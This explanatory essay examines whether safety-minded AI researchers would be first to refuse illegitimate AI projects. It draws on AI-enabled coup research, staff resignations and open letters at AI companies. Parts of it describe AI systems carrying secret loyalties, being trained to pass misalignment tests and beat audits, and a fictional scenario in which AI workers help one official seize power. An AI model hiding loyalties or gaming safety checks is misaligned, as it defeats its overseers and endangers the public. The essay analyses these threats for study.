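# Are safety-minded AI researchers the likeliest to refuse illegitimate AI projects?

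## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

AI safety is the field that studies how to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, above all harm that nobody intended. Some people in the field fear that an AI system more capable than its makers could escape their control and cause a catastrophe. Others worry more that a head of state, a general or a chief executive with sole use of very capable AI might take power that no law or election had given them. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, some of the dynamics that could let an AI system seize power could also let the humans who control it do so.

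Suppose a small group set up an AI project in order to seize power. It would need skilled people to build the AI, and some of them would refuse. A natural guess is that the researchers most worried about AI safety would refuse first, leaving the project short of the people who know best how to keep an AI system under control. This guess combines a claim about who would refuse with a claim about what their absence would do, and the two must be separated before either can be tested.

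### What makes a project illegitimate

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest description of such a project. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar use the term "AI-enabled coup" for a seizure of power by one person or a small group, using advanced AI in place of the soldiers, officials and other supporters that earlier plotters needed. They call such an act "wholly illegitimate" but do not define illegitimate projects in general. A workable definition has to cover a little more than coups. An illegitimate AI project is an AI effort whose purpose or method breaks the law or evades the checks that ought to bind it, and the central case is helping a few people seize power.

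The words about evading checks are there because the law may lag behind. Forethought points out that building a secret loyalty into an AI system (training it to serve one person's hidden interests while it appears to serve everybody) might not currently be illegal. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson said he thought military robots that simply followed the president's instructions might be completely legal under current US law, though he believed they would violate the intention of the Constitution. An engineer ordered to build them could reasonably think the project illegitimate even if it was legal.

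*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts from the outcome, and treats the risk as extreme when most of the world's people would suffer a severe and lasting loss of power. This approach is useful for ranking risks but awkward for predicting refusals, because staff have to decide before anyone knows the outcome, based on what they can see of the project's purpose and methods.

Researchers could often see very little evidence that a project is illegitimate. A project is covert if its organisers hide its existence or real purpose from the public, regulators or most of their own organisation. One of Forethought's fictional scenarios shows how a project can gradually become covert and illegitimate. In 2030 the US government gathers the most advanced AI development into a single effort, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr. Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project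 has an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons. On the advice of an AI that nobody else can consult, he orders his AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. Security tests fail to detect this, and the armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

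Prometheus launches as a public programme with an ordinary national-security purpose. By the time Reeves gives the order that any researcher ought to refuse, he has already replaced the researchers. Staff who wanted to object would have had to do so earlier, over the concentration of authority or the replacement of colleagues, which are much weaker grounds.

### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the argument about safety-minded researchers runs as follows.

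1. An illegitimate AI project needs skilled staff.
2. Some of the people it needs refuse to take part, or its organisers keep them out because they might refuse.
3. Most of those people are safety-minded, meaning that they are seriously concerned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
4. The project therefore loses much of its skill in AI safety.
5. Its AI is then likelier to be misaligned, that is, to pursue aims its developers did not intend.

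An illegitimate AI project needs skilled staff only while people do the work. In April 2025 Forethought judged that secret loyalties would be very hard to insert into a prominent AI system unnoticed, partly because the training took so much technical labour. In the same report, Forethought expects AI to take over that labour, after which a chief executive could have the whole job done without anyone else knowing. The judgement applies to the AI of early 2025, and every advance in automated research weakens it.

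Refusal has better support. Forethought regards human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as one of the main historical checks on power, and its central worry in the report is that AI workers would remove that check. But the organisers of a plot might not want to lose the safety specialists. Davidson told AXRP that the ideal coalition for a company plot would include both the people who shape a model's values and the people who test it for misalignment, since the testers are in a position to notice a hidden loyalty. He added that plotters could manage without the testers if they could read the testers' code and train the AI to pass their tests.

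The claim that most of the objectors would be safety-minded is best treated as an assumption the argument needs, not as Forethought's view. In its report, Forethought discusses refusal by soldiers, civil servants and employees in general, without mentioning their opinions about AI risk. Davidson's explanation of why an American president would struggle to get soldiers to help with a coup also doesn't involve concern about AI safety. He said that soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too.

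Two comments on *AI-enabled coups*, the post that presented the report on the online forum LessWrong, come close to the argument's conclusion. According to one, anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI to carry it out and cannot easily use humans to keep it in check, because most humans oppose the agenda. The other lists things a plotter would probably do that increase the danger from the AI itself, such as training it to conceal its loyalties and beat audits, or carrying out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. Neither comment depends on the objectors being safety-minded. An illegitimate project could be unusually likely to end up with misaligned AI even if the people who refused it were a random sample of the staff, or if nobody refused.

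The assumption still matters for judging how large the extra danger is and whether it would deter a plotter. Forethought thinks people would be less likely to attempt a coup with AI that was obviously misaligned. If the misalignment were hidden, the coup might succeed for a time, until the AI systems took power for themselves. A shortage of safety skill might make organisers hold back if they understood it, and Davidson agreed that worry about misalignment would give a company pause. Otherwise, they would go ahead with less chance of catching the misalignment.

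### Who objects, to what, and how

An objector is someone who refuses to join a project, resigns from it, protests openly against it or reports it because they think it is wrong. Potential objectors include two groups that are easy to confuse. Safety staff are people whose job is AI safety, while safety-minded people are those who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. A chip engineer who worries about human extinction is safety-minded but not safety staff. Someone on a safety team who filters abusive text and thinks talk of catastrophe is overblown is safety staff but not safety-minded. The distinction matters to the argument because a project loses safety skill when it loses people who have that skill, not when a worried recruiter leaves.

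Other employees care mainly about AI ethics, labour or civil liberties, with concerns such as discriminatory systems, working conditions, lost jobs, surveillance, and the use of AI by police and armies. Many of them would have strong reasons to refuse an illegitimate project. Some are also safety-minded, and researchers will misclassify them if they rely on a survey or open letter that covers only safety or only these other concerns.

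Researchers may object to a project because they think it is dangerous or because they think it is illegitimate. Those who object to danger believe the work is reckless or could cause catastrophe. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, reasons this way in his principles for the race to build advanced AI. He would have opposed Trinity, the first nuclear test, if the evidence that it would not ignite the atmosphere had been much weaker, and he thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. His reasoning does not depend on who ordered the test or whether they had the right to. Those who object to illegitimacy believe the work gives someone power they have no right to, or lets them use the system in ways they have no right to. The government employees in Forethought's report who refuse orders they see as illegitimate, or blow the whistle on them, object for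 this reason, and would do so even if the system worked perfectly.

A company that races to build a risky system within the law can be criticized as reckless, but its project may still be legitimate. A ruling party that wants a reliable, low-risk tool for choosing which opponents to prosecute has an illegitimate purpose, even if it builds the tool carefully. So a researcher's resignation over recklessness at a lawful company is weak evidence about whether they would refuse to work on a careful project with an illegitimate purpose.

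Different forms of objection affect a project differently and leave different evidence. People who decline to join take their skill elsewhere and usually leave no record. People who resign also take their skill with them, and outsiders can at least count them, though many never give a reason. A protester may sign a letter and keep working, in which case the project has lost nothing yet. Someone who reports a project to a regulator, a board or a journalist may stop it altogether, possibly without anyone learning who did it. Only declining to join and resigning lead directly to the loss of staff that the argument describes.

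### How often a group objects, and how many objectors it supplies

The claim that safety-minded people are the most likely to refuse is about their objection rate, the proportion of them who object. The claim that objectors are mostly safety-minded is about their share of all objectors. One claim can be true while the other is false, as the example of a company of 1,000 people shows. The company and its numbers are invented and aren't estimates of anything real.

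| Group | Staff | Objection rate | Objectors | Share of objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-minded | 100 | 30% | 30 | 36% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 6% | 54 | 64% |

The safety-minded employees object five times as often as their colleagues but make up only a little more than a third of the objectors, because there are so few of them. If they are a fraction *p* of the staff and object *k* times as often as the others, their share of objectors is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). If *p* is one tenth, they are a majority of objectors only when *k* exceeds nine, which here means their objection rate must be above 54%.

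The opposite error is also possible. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 are safety-minded and one in ten people in each group objects. Sixty of the 100 objectors are then safety-minded, even though concern about safety made no difference to anyone's decision. A list of people who resigned therefore cannot show by itself that safety-minded people are more likely to object. That would also require an estimate of how many safety-minded people the company employed, and companies do not publish that figure.

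The loss of safety skill depends on each group's objection rate. If all the objectors in the table leave, the company keeps 70 of its 100 safety-minded employees and 846 of the other 900. It loses 30% of the first group and 6% of the second, even though most of the objectors were not safety-minded. The argument therefore needs only a weaker version of the third step above, that safety-minded people object at a markedly higher rate than everyone else. Each group's share of the objectors shows who is likely to raise the alarm. In the invented company, someone who watched only the safety-minded would miss nearly two thirds of the people willing to object.

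### Why there is no direct test

A direct test would need an illegitimate AI project that outsiders had uncovered, a list of everyone its organisers had employed or approached, some record of what each person thought about AI risk beforehand, and an account of who objected and why. Nobody is known to have observed such a project. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, and there are few comparable historical cases involving companies. Davidson could point to American fruit companies that arranged coups in poor countries, but he knew of no weapons manufacturer that had tried to seize power with its own products. If a covert project did exist, its early refusals would probably be hidden too, since a person who turned down a vaguely worded job might never learn what they had refused.

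All the evidence is therefore by analogy. The evidence closest in setting comes from resignations and open letters at AI companies from 2018 to 2026, and from surveys that ask AI researchers what they would refuse to do. Refusals in earlier weapons projects, and research on who disobeys orders and who reports wrongdoing, are less similar in setting but deal more directly with secrecy and authority.

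## Were the people who quit AI companies over danger mostly safety staff?

The best-documented resignations over AI danger took place in 2024 at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Because such systems might escape human control, OpenAI also employed people to work on keeping them safe, and many of these people left that year. Most of the departing employees whose exits the press treated as protests worked on safety. How well this supports the idea that safety-minded researchers refuse first depends on how many other employees left for the same reason and kept quiet.

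### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans put together. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher at the company. When it announced the team, OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to steer such a system or stop it from going rogue. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years.

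Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six people who knew the team's work and reported that it never came close to getting that share. OpenAI had not explained how it would calculate the 20%, and its executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between the quarterly budgets. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and he then returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget.

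William Saunders left OpenAI early in 2024 after three years on its alignment teams. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, left in April. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Fortune (2024) mentioned a third researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, alongside them, but OpenAI had reportedly fired him for leaking information, so he doesn't belong in a count of people who quit.

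In mid-May Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and Leike posted "I resigned" right afterwards. Kahn's account contains no reason from Sutskever. Leike explained his reasons a few days later in a thread quoted by the news site OODA Loop. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities, and that they had finally reached a breaking point. He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the culture, as Goldman (2024) reported. He didn't ask anyone to leave with him.

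OpenAI then dissolved Superalignment and moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other groups. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had recently left various teams. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to put much more effort into testing models under development than into theories about making future ones safe. They and Leike therefore disagreed about which kind of safety work mattered, as well as how much to do.

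In October, Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced that he was leaving and that the company was disbanding the team and moving its staff to other teams (Fortune, 2024). Obsolete's article *End of an Era* found hints of larger frustrations in the blog post he wrote to explain his exit, but those hints are too little evidence to count him among those who quit over danger.

### How many left, and out of how many

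The best-known figure comes from *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, August 2024). Kokotajlo, a critic who had left OpenAI four months earlier, told Goldman that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained, a loss of about 14 people, or 47%. He was her only source for the totals, and OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed them in its statement to her. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman names eight people who had left, including John Schulman, another cofounder. Obsolete later gave the share who had left as more than half.

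Some of the people Kokotajlo counted may have left for ordinary reasons. He described them as "individually giving up" and suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he could not speak for all of them. Saunders, Leike and Kokotajlo himself publicly blamed the company's handling of risk. If all three were among his 30 AGI safety staff, then between 10% and 47% of that staff resigned in objection.

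No comparable rate exists for the rest of OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, reported that two high-level executives had left and that Brockman had stepped away for a while. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had left by October. These few prominent cases don't establish a departure rate. Neither do Obsolete's headcount figures for OpenAI, 770 in November 2023 and 1,700 nearly a year later, because a company that is hiring fast can lose many people while it grows.

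The safety staff very probably left OpenAI at a higher rate than their colleagues. If the other 740 employees had left as fast, there would have been about 345 more departures, and reporters followed OpenAI so closely that they would very probably have noticed. But the safety staff were only about 4% of the company. Even if all 14 who left did so over danger, it would have taken only 14 such resignations among the other 740 employees, fewer than one in fifty, to match them. The press would probably not have reported on an infrastructure engineer who was frightened by the work and took a job elsewhere.

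### Exit terms and the Right to Warn

People who left OpenAI also had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. According to Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the company's exit agreement (quoted in Willison 2024), former employees who signed it could never criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies.

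Within days, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision, that it should never have been there, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed the agreements, and it released most of them from those agreements, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

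The agreement's terms make it hard to infer anything from a leaver's silence. Saunders had planned to leave mostly quietly, without stating his reasons, to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. The agreement itself changed his mind, because he could not imagine trusting an organisation to make good decisions about AGI if it would use such terms.

The restrictions may also have kept some groups quieter than others. A researcher whose career is about warning of AI risk has more to gain from speaking than a product engineer who wants to move quietly to another company. If that is right, the public record overstates the safety staff's share of the objectors. This is a guess, but it is the most obvious bias in the record.

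On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about these restrictions, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Four worked at OpenAI and seven had left it. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name.

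The signatories' jobs are harder to establish. Saunders had worked on alignment and Kokotajlo on governance. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* describes Kumar as a former AGI safety researcher, Jacob Hilton as a former reinforcement learning researcher at OpenAI (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good outputs), and Nanda as a research engineer. So at least three of the 13 signatories had safety jobs. There may be more, because the jobs of the six anonymous signatories are unknown and a general title like "research engineer" can cover safety work.

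The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, support open criticism, give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risk after other channels have failed. They wanted these commitments because ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. So they were objecting to danger at companies that might well be acting within the law. An employee of a project that broke the law would have at least some of the protection the signatories lacked.

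Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless without giving many details. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how serious the conduct was or whether any of the signatories had seen something worse than haste.

### Saunders's principles for refusing

Saunders published the reasoning behind his resignation as eight principles. He distrusted choosing whatever seems likely to have the best consequences, because a person may have the facts wrong, or colleagues and managers may be influencing or deceiving them. There were plausible arguments from consequences for joining the Manhattan Project and for using the bomb on Japan. He wanted rules that would still work for someone who was mistaken.

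Two of Saunders's principles apply to any decision that risks a disaster. The people making it should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority they can, which at the very least means involving people with no conflict of interest. They should also impose serious risks on others only with overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater. Saunders would not accept benefits of 1.1 times the costs, but he might accept ten times. He ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest, starting with mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, then safety arguments that the scientific community accepts, and ending with a general feeling that the system is probably fine.

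Four more principles concern races, by which he means doing something otherwise wrong on the grounds that it would be better for you to win than for your rival. Anyone in a race should decide in advance when they would stop, keep checking how close the rival really is, weigh the harm of the rival's winning against the risks of racing, and seriously attempt alternatives such as negotiation. A seventh principle is to give no power to unaccountable people or structures.

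The last principle covers what to do when the others fail. Saunders lists warning signs: managers withhold important information from you or isolate you from power, bad decisions go uncorrected, nobody seriously considers alternatives, or you don't trust the people in charge and see no way to hold them to account. He admits it is hard to know what to do then, but thinks the safest default is to leave.

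Saunders quit largely over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a scheme for rating how dangerous a model is in areas such as cyberattacks, persuasion and weapons. The highest rating, "Critical", was for a system that could endanger humanity as a whole. The first draft did not rule out releasing such a system, and a senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to, and OpenAI adopted one. But the chief executive would still decide whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the internal advisory group, and the company had not made clear whether outsiders would have any part in the decision. Saunders proposed other arrangements and felt ignored. After the board crisis he no longer believed the leadership was acting in good faith.

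Much of this is an objection to danger, but the demands for legitimate authority and accountability would apply equally to a carefully built system that served an illegitimate purpose. Saunders criticises the Manhattan Project for not informing most of Congress, and thinks hiding a programme from the legislature should need an extremely strong justification. The warning signs would also help someone inside a covert project who doesn't know its real purpose, since they could leave simply because their managers were hiding important things from them. Kokotajlo had a similar worry alongside his fear of recklessness. He told Goldman that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power" since the board crisis, though he couldn't see what went on behind the scenes.

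So at least two of the people who quit over danger also cared who was in charge and who could check those in charge. This is some support for the claim that safety-minded people would refuse an illegitimate project. But the sample is small, and Saunders wrote his principles after he resigned, so they are better evidence about the kind of person who leaves than about safety researchers in general.

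Saunders says that many or all of the colleagues who spoke up against releasing Critical systems have since left OpenAI. If the people most willing to argue with a company's leadership quit early over danger, they won't be there to object if it later does something worse.

### Three resignations in 2026

The later departures are more varied. Mrinank Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic, an AI company that markets itself on safety. He resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the "world is in peril". Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he meant several connected crises, from bioterrorism to the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users. He was proud of his work and wanted to study poetry. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes a more pointed line, that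 the team faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Sharma was safety staff and plainly worried, but it isn't clear that he was accusing Anthropic of recklessness.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising based on what they share could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. Global News counted her exit and Sharma's in one wave of departures over safety risks and ethical dilemmas. Hitzig objected to what the company might do with information that users had given it for another purpose. That is closer to an objection to illegitimacy than to a warning about catastrophe, so a count limited to people who fear human extinction would leave her out.

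Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reported that he specialised in pretraining, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general knowledge. This is work on making AI more capable. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks and raced anyway because they trusted no rival to behave better. He urged other researchers to demand different conditions, and suggested that slowing the race might take agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some kinds of capability work.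 ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon was safety-minded, but he worked on pretraining at Anthropic and was not safety staff. Yeni Şafak mentioned his pretraining work, then in the next sentence included him in a string of resignations by "safety-focused researchers". Anyone who used such articles to count departures of safety staff would get the number wrong. His departure took some pretraining expertise from Anthropic but did not reduce the expertise of its safety teams.

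Two safety leads at Anthropic backed parts of his account while still working there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that concern rises with seniority. He thought companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In this case, a man who trained models quit, while two safety staff who agreed with much of what he said stayed. So being very worried or having a safety job doesn't settle whether someone will leave.

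Across the whole period, Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike and Coxon made the clearest public breaks with AI companies over danger, and three of the four had safety jobs. By that count, most were safety staff, but the sample is small, and people who like to explain themselves are more likely to appear in the record.

### Pacing the Frontier

A much larger group of employees had voiced the same kind of fear that summer without resigning. On 28 July 2026, staff of the companies that build the most capable AI published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Since no company or country could easily slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for jointly pacing AI development.

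SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gave 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) cited 1,324 by early August. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a plain-text copy of the list on launch day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories in that copy divide by employer as follows.

| Employer | Signatories, 28 July 2026 | Share |
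|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by role, and the list has too many gaps to produce one. Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, and most of the others gave no title or only a generic one such as "Member of Technical Staff". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes safety researchers as well represented, which is plausible from the names but is not a count.

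The job titles that do appear go well beyond safety. Recruiters, account executives, a network engineer, a labour economist, a company lawyer and several people who work on pretraining signed alongside the heads of alignment teams. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society and that the ability to slow down would be prudent. David Clyde, who does pretraining at OpenAI, said he was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. By the summer of 2026, many of the people at these companies who feared the technology worked outside safety teams.

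Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, however. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and both companies welcomed the statement (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), so employees there who signed were agreeing with management. The 267 anonymous signatures suggest that some people still saw a risk in signing.

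The signatories also disagreed about the danger. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while its competitors advanced. Some comments were about power more than accidents. Luke Drago, of the AI company Thinking Machines, warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was deeply wary of how any government might use such technology. These few comments are the part of the statement most relevant to illegitimate projects.

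The list's most telling evidence about resignations over danger may be where the earlier leavers had gone. Leike was working at Anthropic by then, and entries under the names of Saunders, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov, who had all left OpenAI in 2024, also give Anthropic as their employer. If these are the same people, they were still willing to help build advanced AI, and had left either because they no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders or because they preferred Anthropic. Coxon's name is also on the list, and he quit six weeks later.

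## Who objects when the dispute is over power, surveillance or weapons?

Other disputes at AI companies have been more about who should control the company, or how armies and police should be able to use its AI, than about danger. Of the AI cases, these are the closest to objections that a project is illegitimate.

These disputes were over much less than a coup. The companies and the Pentagon presented their military contracts as lawful, and the contracts had defenders inside and outside the companies. Someone who worked happily on a lawful contract might still refuse at once to help overthrow a government. The people who objected are therefore probably a minority of those who would object to something plainly illegitimate, and they may differ from the rest in politics or temperament.

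### Control of OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, giving almost no reason except that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Three days later, employees sent the board an open letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman and resigned. About 500 people had signed by that morning, and more than 700 of about 770 by the next day. Altman returned within the week.

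Safety leaders took part. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, signed the letter, and so did Lilian Weng, who ran OpenAI's safety systems team. Leike publicly called on the board to resign. Safety staff may still have held out more often than their colleagues. If ten of 70 holdouts had worked on AGI safety, that group of roughly 30 people would have supplied a seventh of the holdouts. But nobody appears to have published a breakdown by team, and the few dozen people who never signed may include some who were away.

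The signatories used the threat of resignation to overturn a decision that the board had the legal power to make, and so weakened the main check on their chief executive. Many of them blamed the board, since four directors had thrown the company into chaos and would not explain why. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Whatever their motives, the episode counts against expecting staff to stop a seizure of power, because employees who can stop a project by leaving can also protect its leader by threatening to leave.

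The next big dispute over control produced far fewer objectors, and they came from a narrower group. OpenAI planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The change would have ended the nonprofit's control. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked a federal court to accept a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that the company had used it to recruit people like them. They were objecting to illegitimacy, since the dispute was over who would be entitled to direct the company.

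None of the 12 was a current employee, and most had worked on safety or policy. Saunders, Jeffrey Wu and Carroll Wainwright had been on alignment teams, Steven Adler had run safety evaluations, and Kokotajlo, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry and Gretchen Krueger had worked on governance or policy research. Safety staff were almost certainly over-represented, given how small a part of OpenAI they were. But four of the 12 had also signed the Right to Warn letter the year before, so some of them already knew each other and were used to criticising the company in public.

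In the same month, former OpenAI staff signed an open letter against the restructuring. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that under the new structure the nonprofit would grow as the for-profit grew. The organisers pointed out that none of the former staff who signed worked at Anthropic, presumably to counter suspicion that they were helping a rival. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

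### The case for the military contracts

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human deciding. Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Mother Jones' *The AI Industry's Moment of Gloom, Doom, and Profit* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Anthropic's model, Claude, for intelligence assessments and target identification in strikes on Iran.

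When the negotiations failed, the Trump administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth held that his department needed the flexibility to use commercial AI in all lawful operations, according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*. Voters choose the government, and Congress and the courts set limits on its armed forces, but nobody elected the head of an AI company to decide which lawful operations may go ahead. On this view, a company that sets its own conditions is claiming power it has no right to. Altman made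 a similar point when he said it was bad for society if companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

The companies also denied that they had given up the limits Anthropic wanted. OpenAI told NPR that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons while leaving room for responsible national security work. But Altman admitted, in a memo to staff that he later published, that the company had rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

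Google signed its contract in April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that the contract allowed "any lawful government purpose" and barred autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operational decisions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks. In February 2025, Google had already dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited global competition for AI leadership.

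Critics thought that the word "lawful" gave too little protection. Legislators wrote surveillance law before AI could sift everyone's data cheaply, so a government might profile its citizens on a huge scale without breaking it. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so a company would be unable to see how the military was using its model. Both objections concern power that has outgrown its checks. They fit the wider definition of an illegitimate project if the critics are right that the checks ought to bind, but the two sides disagree about that. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is easier to assess, because a federal judge described the supply-chain label as illegal retaliation for protected speech.

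### Staff letters from 2018 to 2026

Google employees had protested against military AI before. In 2018 the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. A protest letter had more than 3,100 signatures when newspapers reported it in early April, and eventually about 4,000, out of roughly 85,000 people at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Several employees resigned. Google declined to renew the contract, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. Very few of the signatories can have been AI safety researchers, because there were far fewer than 4,000 of them worldwide in 2018.

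The 2024 protest began inside Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, where staff drafted a letter on 16 May asking leaders to end military users' access to DeepMind's technology and set up a body to prevent such use in future. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reports about 200 signatures, or 5% of the laboratory. The signatories wrote that their objection was not about any particular conflict. TIME, which saw the letter, described a dispute between the AI division, which had promised never to work on military technology, and the Cloud business, which was selling DeepMind's AI to governments and their armed forces. Google replied that it was following its AI principles and that Project Nimbus, its contract with the Israeli government, did not cover sensitive military work. Protest was risky by then, since Google had fired dozens of staff that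 year who spoke out against Nimbus.

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter responding to the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic. They urged their leaders to refuse to let the companies' models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organisers, who said they had no connection to any AI company, checked that each signatory was a current employee.

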